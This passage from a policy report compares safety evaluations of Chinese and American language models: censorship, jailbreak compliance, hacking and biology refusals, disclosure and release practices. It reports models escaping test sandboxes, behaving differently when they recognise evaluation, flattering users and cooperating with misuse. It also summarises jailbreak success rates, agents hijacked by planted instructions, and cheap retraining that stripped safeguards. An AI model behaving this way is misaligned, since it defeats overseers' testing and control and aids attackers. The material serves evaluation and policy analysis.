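In 2024, Yu made an early comparison of this kind in *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*. She tested four Chinese models on Hugging Face, and three of them also on platforms that serve Chinese users. Baichuan and Alibaba's Qwen answered some political questions differently depending on the platform. On Hugging Face, for instance, Qwen defended a right to mock national leaders, but on the Chinese platform it denied that free speech was a universal standard. DeepSeek kept to the party's positions on both. A model from the start-up 01.AI, which she could test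 only on Hugging Face, showed no sign of censorship. She asked few questions, and Qwen and Baichuan sometimes contradicted themselves when she repeated one.

Her results help explain why later accounts of downloaded models conflict. The Wall Street Journal reported that much of the censorship vanished when American researchers ran Chinese models themselves, while Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censorship persisted. Both can be right, because developers differ in how much they censor through training and how much through filters. Naseh and colleagues thought R1 was the first model to carry this kind of censorship in its published weights, though Yu had already seen an earlier DeepSeek model on Hugging Face repeat official positions.

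Even censorship trained into a model's weights can be easy to bypass. Naseh and colleagues bypassed it on a local copy of R1 for about 98 percent of the prompts they tried. R1 had evidently learned a good deal about the forbidden subjects, and later training taught it not to discuss them. Slant is harder to remove than refusals. *Guided Intelligence*, a report on the website of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, tested for both and found that developers who build products on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's "information guidance", its policy of steering public opinion.

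Many tests don't separate the model's refusals from the provider's filtering. Pan and Xu reached their models through APIs, which can include some of that filtering but may miss restrictions in the app. When they tested the chatbots by hand, Ernie Bot would end a conversation after certain questions and erase it from the user's history. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3, cautions that some of its refusal figures reflect the provider's behaviour as well as the model's.

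### Chinese, English and other languages

The Interim Measures protect the party's control over what people in mainland China read, and most of those people write to chatbots in Chinese. A developer that wanted to satisfy the rules with the least harm to its foreign business would censor answers in Chinese most heavily.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking fits that description closely. In November 2025, CAISI found that the model's Chinese answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. DeepSeek's V3.1 showed a smaller difference between languages on an earlier, narrower set of questions. It agreed with misleading talking points in 12 percent of its Chinese answers and 5 percent of its English ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models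 Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

Other researchers found that language mattered less. All the models Pan and Xu tested refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, based on more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots, reports that DeepSeek refused most often and describes answers in English, French and Japanese as almost identical to those in Mandarin.

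These results probably differ because the tests measured different things. CAISI scored agreement with a list of talking points, while the others looked mainly at refusals and evasions. The three chatbots also came with their developers' filters, which can block a question about Tiananmen in any language. Developers have made different choices, so a finding about Kimi doesn't carry over to DeepSeek.

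### Requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks

Tests of dangerous requests are harder to compare, because researchers sometimes ask directly and sometimes use a jailbreak. Direct requests show what the developer trained the model to refuse, while jailbreaks test how well that training holds up.

The most quoted figures come from jailbreaks. In early 2025 the network company Cisco reported that R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts in its test, which covered subjects such as cybercrime and chemical recipes. OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26 percent of the time, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, which CAISI called DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8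 percent for the American reference models. In simulations, AI agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on frontier American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

Newer Chinese models have done better, at least when the harmful purpose is obvious. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks on software flaws in ten tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose. On sensitive biological questions, it complied less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones, and its answers contained more relevant detail.

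The same model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (research that can serve both medicine and weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI's findings are consistent with CAISI's if SaferAI's tasks were more like CAISI's ten attack-building tasks than its 30 openly malicious requests. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse based more on stated bad intentions than on the danger of the work.

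*Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026) summarises an evaluation of Kimi K2.5 by researchers from several universities and from programmes including the Anthropic Fellows. Kimi was about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in areas with both peaceful and harmful uses, but it refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It initially refused every request in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. An expert then retrained it in about ten hours, with less than $500 of computing, and its refusal rate fell to 5 percent while it kept nearly all its abilities.

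Its successor K3 was no more likely to refuse hacking requests. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in their tests. K3 completed the whole simulated break-in of a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the most capable American models. The institutes had switched off the American companies' outer layer of safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the test does not show how much more often K3 complies than the American products the public uses.

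### Loss of control

Refusals are a poor measure of loss-of-control risk, because the danger is what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Evaluators instead look for deception, disobedience or cooperation with misuse. In the evaluation of Kimi K2.5 that Clark describes, an automated audit scored the model substantially higher for misaligned behaviour, flattery and cooperation with misuse than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. He considered this the largest difference between the Chinese and American models, larger than the gaps in biology and hacking.

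Chinese organisations have found problems too. Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from about 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Its report on the first quarter of 2026, announced in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, found that safeguards against misuse had improved but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the monitor on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In an August update, the risk indices were several times higher and several models were past a key threshold.

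Those indices alone can't show how well Chinese rules work. The monitor covers developers from several countries, and a risk index can rise because models have become more capable, even if their safeguards haven't changed. A new version of a test can also shift scores. But the split in the first quarter is relevant because it suggests that developers can improve refusals without making models any easier to control.

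A Shanghai laboratory with links to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models for behaviours that could lead to a loss of control. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the laboratory found the basic building blocks already present and measurable. The column gives no rates and the test included no closed models for comparison, so the result can't show whether open-weight or Chinese models are worse than others. It does show that Chinese researchers can measure these behaviours, although the filing system doesn't require them to.

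All such measurements share the weakness that a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would in use. In its audit of Kimi K3, Anzen Research found that the model almost always recognised that it was being evaluated, and that its rate of misaligned behaviour changed several-fold with the test settings.

### Both kinds of refusal in the same models

The table lists the few cases in which researchers have tested the same model on both political and dangerous content. The figures come from different tests, so they can be compared within a cell but not down a column.

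| Model | Political content | Dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Censored about 10,030 prompts that three American models did not flag as unsafe (Naseh and colleagues) | With jailbreaks, blocked none; o1-preview gave harmful answers to 26% (Fortune) |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese (CAISI); 2% of answers satisfactory (China Media Project) | With a jailbreak, complied with 94%; American models, 8% (CAISI) |
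| DeepSeek V3.1, August 2025 | Agreed with misleading talking points in 12% of Chinese and 5% of English answers; American models, 2 to 3% (TechRepublic) | No more secure than R1-0528 (CAISI) |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Refused more than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, less than DeepSeek V3.2 (Clark) | Refused far fewer weapons-related requests than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (Clark) |

Every row fits the prediction that Chinese models refuse more where the rules are strict and less elsewhere. R1-0528 is the clearest case because CAISI tested it on both political questions and dangerous requests. It was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested by the end of 2025, and it was far easier to misuse than the American models.

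However, the table compares ordinary political questions with dangerous requests that came with a jailbreak. When users tried to get around both kinds of training, R1's training to recite official positions held up no better than its training to refuse to help criminals. Naseh and colleagues got past the political censorship on about 98 percent of prompts, and Fortune reported that R1 also strayed from the party line in Cisco's tests.

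Without jailbreaks, the contrast is narrower than it appears from the headline figures. Kimi K2.5 refused every request on HarmBench, and GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious ones. Chinese developers train models to refuse plain requests for serious harm, even though the official tests don't require questions about weapons or hacking. Their models are weaker at refusing requests that could have an innocent purpose, such as an advanced question about a virus or a task in software security. Refusing these requests also hurts developers most, because many legitimate scientists and programmers ask the same things.

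### Explanations other than regulation

Chinese models might repeat the party's views without any state instructions to developers, simply because they learned from the Chinese internet, which censors have been editing for decades. Good evidence supports part of this explanation. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of censorship bias in every model evaluated. Fortune (2026) describes a study in Nature that traced how Chinese state media reach models through training data and identified more than three million relevant documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset. Fortune concludes that China's information controls may also affect American models, though nobody has shown that Beijing manipulated them deliberately.

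Training data can't account for most of the political gap, though. American models also learn from Chinese text, but they agreed with only 2 to 3 percent of the misleading talking points in CAISI's questions, and none of Pan and Xu's foreign models refused more than 2.8 percent of questions. Training on a censored internet also leaves gaps or bias in a model's knowledge, whereas R1 skips its usual reasoning and gives a scripted answer. Researchers were able to get R1 to answer questions on these subjects, so the information must have been in its training data.

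Chinese labs may also spend less on safety than American ones, which would explain weak safeguards regardless of the rules. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) is consistent with this, though companies may have run tests that they did not publish. Clark suggests that more capable models tend to have better safeguards, at least superficially, since Kimi K2.5's problems were less severe than those of DeepSeek V3.2. Lower safety spending is a good explanation for weak safeguards on pathogens and hacking, but it doesn't explain how the models handle politics, where Chinese labs have evidently put in more work than American ones.

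Open weights also distort the comparison. For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without extra filters, as many users would. It tested the American models with the companies' full safeguards, including separate programs that detect dangerous questions. This fairly compares what a criminal can obtain, but it exaggerates the difference between the models themselves. Z.ai's own hosted service might block more. The $500 retraining of Kimi K2.5 was also possible only because Moonshot had published the weights.

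None of this explains why the same weights are strict on political questions and lax on dangerous requests. Downloaded copies of R1 run without DeepSeek's filters for questions about either Tiananmen or explosives, yet the effects of political training are still easy to see.

### The interests of the evaluators

Most of the figures come from Americans, some of whom have a stake in the result. CAISI's duties include representing American interests abroad and helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards. When it published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, and the Anthropic Fellows Program took part in the study he describes. Pan and Xu disclose that they own shares in American technology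 companies but say this did not influence their work.

Such interests could affect which failures evaluators look for and what they count as propaganda, but are less likely to have produced the overall pattern. CAISI has also published findings favorable to Chinese developers, such as that Kimi K2 Thinking is relatively uncensored in English and that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking better than other open-weight models. Naseh and colleagues work at universities and with a group that monitors Chinese internet censorship, and anyone can repeat their tests on R1's weights. The Chinese evaluators are at least as worried about loss of control as the American ones are.

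A more serious gap is the lack of tests on subjects sensitive in the West. Clark noticed that the Kimi study compared models on subjects sensitive in China but not on these, which makes it hard to tell repression from cultural familiarity. American developers may also steer their models away from some political controversies. Lim and Röttger (2026) designed a more balanced test, with 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese on 60 political issues from China and the United States. A test like this can show whether every developer steers its models away from subjects sensitive in its own country or whether Chinese models are unusual.

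### How much of the pattern regulation explains

Regulation is the most likely main cause of political censorship in Chinese models. The censorship follows the subjects on the official lists, it is far stronger in Chinese models than in foreign ones, and for Qwen and Baichuan it was stronger on platforms subject to Chinese rules than on Hugging Face. The CAC's account of a 2025 campaign in Beijing, quoted by Pan and Xu, is direct evidence of officials changing companies' systems. According to that account, Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content.

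Pan and Xu nevertheless warn that their study compares models at a single point in time and cannot prove that regulation causes the difference. Chinese companies censored themselves long before the Interim Measures existed, and a chatbot that insulted Xi would get its developer into trouble under older laws. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of the 2023 rules from that of the wider system of political control. Either way, the companies have changed their models to suit the state, so the distinction matters mainly for judging what the filing procedure itself achieves.

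The tests show that China's rules have not brought its developers up to the American level in refusing dangerous requests, but they don't show that the rules made the models more dangerous. American developers built most of their safeguards against weapons and hacking without a federal law requiring them, so the difference between the countries is due more to companies' choices than to regulation. Work on political content might conceivably have drawn staff and money away from other safety work in China, but none of these experiments tests that.

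The results for R1-0528 also show that a filing in China is weak evidence that a model will refuse dangerous requests. DeepSeek had already filed its service, and R1-0528 avoided nearly every political question in China Media Project's test, but with a jailbreak it complied with almost all of CAISI's malicious requests.

A more precise test would put political questions and dangerous requests to both a model's downloadable weights and its CAC-approved app. The difference would show what the developer added for the Chinese market. If the app blocked many more questions about Taiwan but few more about pathogens, regulation would be the likely reason.

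## What Chinese developers test, publish and hold back at release

Outside testers have supplied most of the public evidence on how Chinese models handle pathogens and hacking, because the developers rarely publish safety results. An October 2026 review by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The firm found published safety results that it could match to a specific model for only 31 of them (3.6 percent). Nine (1.1 percent) had such a result by the day of launch.

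### How the count adds up

SemiAnalysis accepted only concrete results for a specific model version, according to SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article on a Russian security news site. These could cover harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. The table sorts all 857 releases, and two of its rows were calculated by subtraction.

| What the developer published | Releases | Share |
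|---|---|---|
| A result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result for that model, after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| A result for that model, timing not reported (by subtraction) | 6 | 0.7% |
| Something about safety, but no result for that model (by subtraction) | 13 | 1.5% |
| Nothing found | 813 | 94.9% |

SecurityLab does not make it entirely clear whether the 16 late results are among the 31. They must be, because subtracting the 813 leaves only 44 releases, and 31 plus 16 is 47. The analysts may have been unable to date the other six. The 13 releases in the fourth row probably came with general statements about safety or with results that covered a family of models.

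The late results came a median of 42 days after launch, and the slowest took 349 days. A company can still act on a late result if the model runs on its own servers, but six weeks is enough time for copies of an open-weight model to spread beyond anyone's control.

Few of the results dealt with catastrophic risk. Of the nine documents available at launch, four described how the model behaved in safety tests. Only three documents covered a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological harm, and SecurityLab reports that the one for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment.

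### What the count cannot capture

SemiAnalysis counted publications, so companies may have run tests that it missed. Some private testing certainly happens in China, because a developer that files a public chatbot has to submit a security assessment, which the CAC does not publish. A developer could test its model on thousands of questions, send the results to officials and still be counted among the 813.

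Chinese rules therefore require companies to report safety information to the state but give them little reason to share it with anyone else. Publishing the filings would still not provide the missing information on catastrophic risk, because the assessments follow a list of 31 risks that includes neither weapons nor hacking.

State-affiliated testers also publish only part of what they find. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, released evaluations of 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine of them as medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT has found serious risks in other tests too, but mostly reports them without naming the models. AI Safety in China reported that a state-affiliated think tank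 also tested coding models in 2025 and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Anonymous results are of some use to regulators and companies, but a hospital or bank can't use them to choose a model.

The large number of models also affects the percentages. The nine companies released 857 models in less than six years, or about 17 a year each, which is far more than any of them could train from scratch. Most must be smaller, specialised or updated versions of other models. A company that tested its largest model thoroughly and then published eight reduced versions without separate results would score one out of nine.

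If only one release in ten was a major new model, and every published safety result belonged to one of those, then 31 of about 86 major models, or 36 percent, would have had a result at some point, but only roughly 10 percent would have had one by launch. Both percentages would be higher if fewer of the releases were major. Old and minor models don't fully explain the lack of published results. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and are mostly recent, 93 percent had none.

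### The promises of 2024

Several of these companies had promised to do more. In May 2024 Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining how it would assess severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Signatories also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

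Zhipu did not publish a framework by the deadline. The summit's organisers could not penalise companies for missing it, and several signatories from other countries also missed it.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and be more open about what the models can do and where they fall short. These promises were broader than the Seoul commitments and easier to keep, since they set no level of risk at which a company would have to stop.

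SemiAnalysis's totals start in 2021, so they do not show whether disclosure rose after the pledges. Even if all nine results available at launch had come from the 21 months after December 2024, that would be only one per company. The promise to test is harder to judge, because a company can test without publishing the results. CAICT has since used the same alliance to recruit companies for its 2026 safety evaluations, so the pledge may at least have made it easier for outsiders to get models to test.

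### From Kimi K3 to Hy4

The detailed public account of how well Kimi K3 could hack came from British and American government testers, a week after Moonshot released the model in July 2026.

Developers handled several later releases differently. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, lists five examples, all of them reported since September.

| Model | What the developer did | Risk it addresses | Timing |
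|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Let vetted security partners test it first and published the weights last | Misuse, especially hacking | Before the weights came out |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Reduced its hacking ability | Cyberattack | By late October |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | Limited its training on hacking and published outside evaluations | Cyberattack and biological misuse, among others | Training limits before launch, evaluations after it |
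| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Commissioned an outside assessment | Loss of control | Apparently months after release |
| Latest flagship (Alibaba) | Added guardrails and kept the more powerful version closed | Not specified | At release |

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the best documented. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite it as an example of how to release a powerful open-weight model. Citing dual-use risks, the company first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened the API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The account is partly Z.ai's own, since three of its employees helped write the document with Concordia AI staff. But Concordia AI's newsletter had already reported the staged release by 10 September.

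Z.ai and Moonshot both opened a service before publishing the model's weights, Z.ai with GLM-5.3 and Moonshot with K3. That delay is not in itself a safety measure. GLM-5.3 differs from K3 because outsiders tested it during the delay, while Z.ai could still have decided to withhold the weights.

Tencent published more than any other Chinese developer. When it launched Hy4 on 4 November, it promised to publish the weights and system cards "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026). A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. Hy4's system card is 81 pages long and includes independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. Tencent published the weights on 20 November under a licence that allows anyone to modify the model and sell products built on it, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights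 with million-token context* (2026).

By SemiAnalysis's standard, Hy4 would still count as a late disclosure, because the card followed the launch. Tencent had also published the weights of a preview version on 28 August, the day the preview was released. According to Tencent's announcement, the preview had 770 billion parameters and used 49 billion of them for each token, the same as the final model. Anyone had therefore been able to download a large Tencent model for over two months without waiting for the evaluations. Testing the final version still made sense because it is more capable, but the wait protected the public only against what Tencent had added since August. The wait for the smaller Hy4 flash was even shorter, at two days according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026).

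Much less is public about DeepSeek's assessment. Thorbecke reports that the company hired a third party to examine whether V4 Pro could escape human control, but she doesn't identify the assessor or give the result. CAISI had tested V4 Pro in April 2026, so if the assessment took place in the autumn, people had already been using the model for about half a year, and the findings came too late to affect its release. DeepSeek could still use them for its next model.

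### How well the new measures would hold

Users can alter a model with open weights, and its refusals often don't survive the changes. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples, which the model itself could be made to write, was enough to undo its safety training. They consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data more durable, because nobody can reactivate a skill that the model never learned. In the studies they cite, filtering made models much harder to retrain for harm without worsening their performance on unrelated tasks.

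Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, reports that Tencent limited the cybersecurity data it used to train Hy4, to reduce the risk of misuse. Tencent's press release describes the remaining data as defensive. But defence and attack overlap heavily, since someone who finds a flaw in order to repair it has also found a way in. Users can also get around the filtering by giving the model the missing information in a document or letting it search the web.

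Thorbecke doesn't explain how Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. The reduction could last if Moonshot left relevant material out of the training data, but if it trained the ability away afterwards, it may only have hidden it. Researchers have undone the best "unlearning" techniques by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Either way, K3 remains available, so criminals can still use its hacking skills.

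Tse and colleagues turn such lessons into a procedure for deciding on a release. Before publishing weights, a developer should attack its own model as a well-equipped criminal would, for example by retraining it for biological or cyber misuse, and then judge the altered version instead of the polite original. It should place the model in one of three zones:

- A green model is acceptable even in its worst altered form, and the developer can publish the weights.
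- A yellow model is tolerable only with precautions, such as staged release or access for approved users.
- A red model has crossed a line in a field such as biological threats or cyberattack, and the developer suspends its release.

They also recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since nobody can monitor its users or withdraw it. This is stricter than anything in the 2025 standard. The document resembles what Zhipu promised in Seoul, but it appeared about 21 months after the deadline and makes recommendations to developers in general.

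One part of the procedure could leave many Chinese models with only light checks. Tse and colleagues want the scrutiny to depend on how a model compares with the best closed ones. They would give a model that beats them the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, and one well below them only simplified checks and self-governance. They reason that a weaker model adds little to what criminals can already obtain. But most of the best closed models are American and come with filters, monitoring and the threat of a cancelled account, so an open model that trails them by several months can still be the most useful one for a criminal. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks twelfth on Artificial Analysis's index, so a developer could use this rule to argue for lighter checks. Tse and colleagues do warn that a series of small, individually acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one.

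They leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, though the red lines they adopt from a companion framework do include it. Of her five examples, Thorbecke links only DeepSeek's assessment specifically to loss of control. The safety section of Tencent's press release is mostly about hacking and biology. Elsewhere in the release, Tencent presents recursive self-improvement as progress. It says Hy4 has already optimised the systems used to train smaller models and is "advancing into the next stage". Seven weeks earlier, TC260 had named recursive self-improvement as a reason for vigilance.

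### What caused the change

The best-supported explanation is that Chinese models became good enough at hacking to cause serious harm, and that a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 made this hard to ignore. Official pressure probably helped, but no public account shows regulators demanding any of these measures. Commercial motives alone could explain Alibaba's decision and may have influenced others.

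One reason to think so is that the measures concern hacking. Z.ai gave security partners the first look at its model, Moonshot reduced its model's hacking skills and Tencent limited hacking data. In the week of K3's launch, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), OpenAI models reportedly found an unknown flaw in another company's software during an internal evaluation and escaped their sealed test environment. K3 got past a British testing sandbox in August, and Z.ai's staged release followed within weeks. By contrast, Chinese developers did not visibly change how they released models after Cisco reported in early 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 had blocked none of the harmful prompts in Cisco's tests. R1 was easy to misuse but could do much less damage than the newer models.

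Thorbecke gives regulators more credit, citing the planned AI legislation and TC260's latest Safety Governance Framework as signs of growing pressure at home. Tse and colleagues provide some documentary support for this by presenting their procedure as in line with TC260's advice that open-source developers disclose risks and define prohibited uses. But they also cite a United Nations panel and two international scientific reports for similar purposes, so TC260 was one influence among several.

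The timing also makes it hard to treat the official texts as the cause. TC260 published the framework on 14 September, after Z.ai had begun its staged release. The state planning body made its announcement on legislation one day before Tencent launched Hy4, whose training data the company must have chosen much earlier. In mid-November, after Tencent and Moonshot had already acted, the party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

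Xi's speech in July came early enough that it could have affected releases. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, it was his first known mention of losing control of AI in particular, though the *Forum* doubts that China's leaders worry about the same technical failures as foreign safety researchers. Earlier speeches had little visible effect on releases. AI Safety in China reported that Ding Xuexiang, one of the party's seven top leaders, told the Davos meeting in January 2025 that a driver who can't control the brakes can't safely accelerate. Developers went on publishing models without safety results for another year and a half. Officials have also sent the opposite message, as in September 2026, when the foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow frontier development as "fearmongering", according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*.

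Officials may have pressed Moonshot privately, since they already tell companies informally what they dislike in a chatbot's political answers. The draft export catalogue is a more specific possible motive, because it would restrict AI that finds software vulnerabilities and officials had consulted companies on it beforehand. Less than two weeks after the draft appeared, Concordia AI's newsletter reported Moonshot's curb on hacking. A lab that expected such rules would have had good reason to make its next model less skilled at hacking, but nobody has reported that this was Moonshot's motive.

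Commercial interest alone could explain why Alibaba keeps its best model closed. Once the weights are public, rival cloud companies can run the same model and undercut its developer on price. Even a short delay has commercial value. For 16 days, customers could get the final Hy4 only from Tencent. Profit explains less well why Moonshot weakened its model, because software companies pay for help finding flaws in their own code and Moonshot could have sold them that capability.

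Some Chinese researchers worry openly about where their work is leading, but their worries don't always lead them to favour caution. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates part of a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes the low-level code that makes DeepSeek's models run fast. Liu expected AI to match him at his job within six months to a year. He kept working because he thought other companies would build the same systems if he stopped, and he feared that a few firms would keep the best AI for themselves. His solution was to make frontier models cheap and open to everyone, which favours releasing their weights.

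Company leaders are similarly divided. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that self-improving AI will require international cooperation to be safe. But jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The people who wrote Z.ai's part of the release procedure evidently take misuse seriously, and they may have pushed internally for the staged release of GLM-5.3. There is no comparable sign that researchers' concerns decided how the other four developers released their models.

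## What compliance costs developers in time, money and performance

A large Chinese lab can file a chatbot for very little money. The wait before launch is a bigger burden, but it mostly affects the first version of a service. There is little evidence that the content rules have slowed frontier training, and these labs lose far more time to limits on computing power.

### Fees, paperwork and waiting

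ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* gives the most detailed prices. ChinaTalk posed as a student start-up that had adapted Alibaba's Qwen model and asked vendors on the shopping site Taobao to handle the filing, for which they quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). One vendor promised to write the documents in 15 working days and expected the CAC's review to take about four months. ChinaTalk says the review usually takes two to five months, and a company that fails and has to start again may wait up to a year.

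Vendors' estimates of how long the compliance process takes roughly match Beijing's official average of two months, even though vendors have reason to make it sound difficult. One warned that some industries need more than 500 pages of documents. A vendor's fee covers only the paperwork, and the developer still has to make the model meet the requirements.

Some companies recover their compliance costs through local subsidies. Many cities and districts offer rewards, research refunds or computing subsidies only to companies that have completed a filing. These payments can reach hundreds of thousands or millions of yuan. Many of the schemes accept only first-time filers, locally registered companies or models above a minimum size, so a start-up can't count on the money even though it faces the same compliance requirements as Alibaba.

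According to ChinaTalk, the cost and delay probably barely register for major labs. But *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), drawing on conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, found that labs treat safety as a compliance duty and already consider the existing rules burdensome. Both accounts can be right if the burden is mainly staff time and lost freedom rather than fees.

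Few staffing figures are public. Yu found in DeepSeek's technical report that the company had set up a 20-person group to write safety test cases. At an assumed 500,000 yuan per person, the group would cost 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) a year, though it covered several kinds of safety. Software can't easily replace such people. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese censorship still relies on human reviewers for ambiguous cases, because internet users write in slang and coded language that programs miss.

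Much larger estimates of the compliance market deserve little trust. BotSmart, a company that sells compliance services, valued China's AI safety market at more than 89 billion yuan in 2024 and forecast 242 billion by 2028. It put annual growth at 22.3 percent, but its market values imply about 28 percent.

### When a delay matters

The clearest delays came in 2023, before the filing procedure was settled. Baidu released Ernie Bot to invited users in March and opened it to the public only on 31 August, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, though it may also have needed some of those five months to improve the product. Around the time the measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders.

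Labs seem to repeat the public procedure only rarely when they upgrade a chatbot. A five-month review would be a serious handicap if it applied to every new model. Moonshot usually publishes a major model every six months, so each one would reach Chinese users just before its successor was ready.

A lab can keep training while it waits for its filing to be approved, because the Interim Measures exempt research, and it can sell its model abroad. Graylin and colleagues report that text chatbots earn little in China and that a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from other countries. A slow filing therefore deprives a frontier lab of Chinese users and their feedback, but does not necessarily reduce its income or research time much.

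### Alibaba's request on training data

Rules on training data could affect a model's abilities more directly, and Alibaba has asked for looser ones. In early 2024, its research institute and a partner institute in Fujian published *Large Language Model's Training Data White Paper*. In it, Fu, Wang and colleagues credited regulators with easing the data rules in July 2023 but still considered the remaining ones severe. Developers had to record all personal information in their training data and obtain consent for it, and find and delete material that might infringe intellectual property. Fu and colleagues wanted regulators to stop restricting training data and instead regulate what models produce, with remedies for any harm afterwards. They wrote that a shortage of data had to some extent held back China's attempt to catch up in foundation models.

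Alibaba would gain from such a change, but academics have proposed it too. In *Study on constraints and policy responses*, Lin (2025) recommended "lenient entry, strict exit" supervision and an exemption from intellectual property rules. Lin blames the shortage of good Chinese training data partly on regulation and partly on the commercial environment and poor access to public data.

The 2025 standard did not grant the request, although officials may not enforce all of its data rules strictly.

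Alibaba's complaint was mainly about privacy and copyright, but Fu and colleagues also criticised deleting harmful content. They argued that labelling some of it as unsafe teaches a model to recognise danger better than removing it does. They also thought that governing the internet through deletion had left developers too little good public text expressing the Chinese values that officials want models to learn.

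State secrecy adds to the shortage of training data. Chinese courts put more than 23 million judgments online in 2020 but only about 3 million in 2023. This leaves developers with less material for training legal models, though the decline is unrelated to the AI rules.

Alibaba's proposal suits a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, where it can filter each answer. It works much less well for open-weight models, because nobody can police the output of a downloaded copy.

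### Does censorship make models worse?

Ciel Qi argued in *AI in Chains* in 2023 that compliance would weaken models. A model learns from broad and varied data, so removing everything officials might consider false or harmful should make it less capable.

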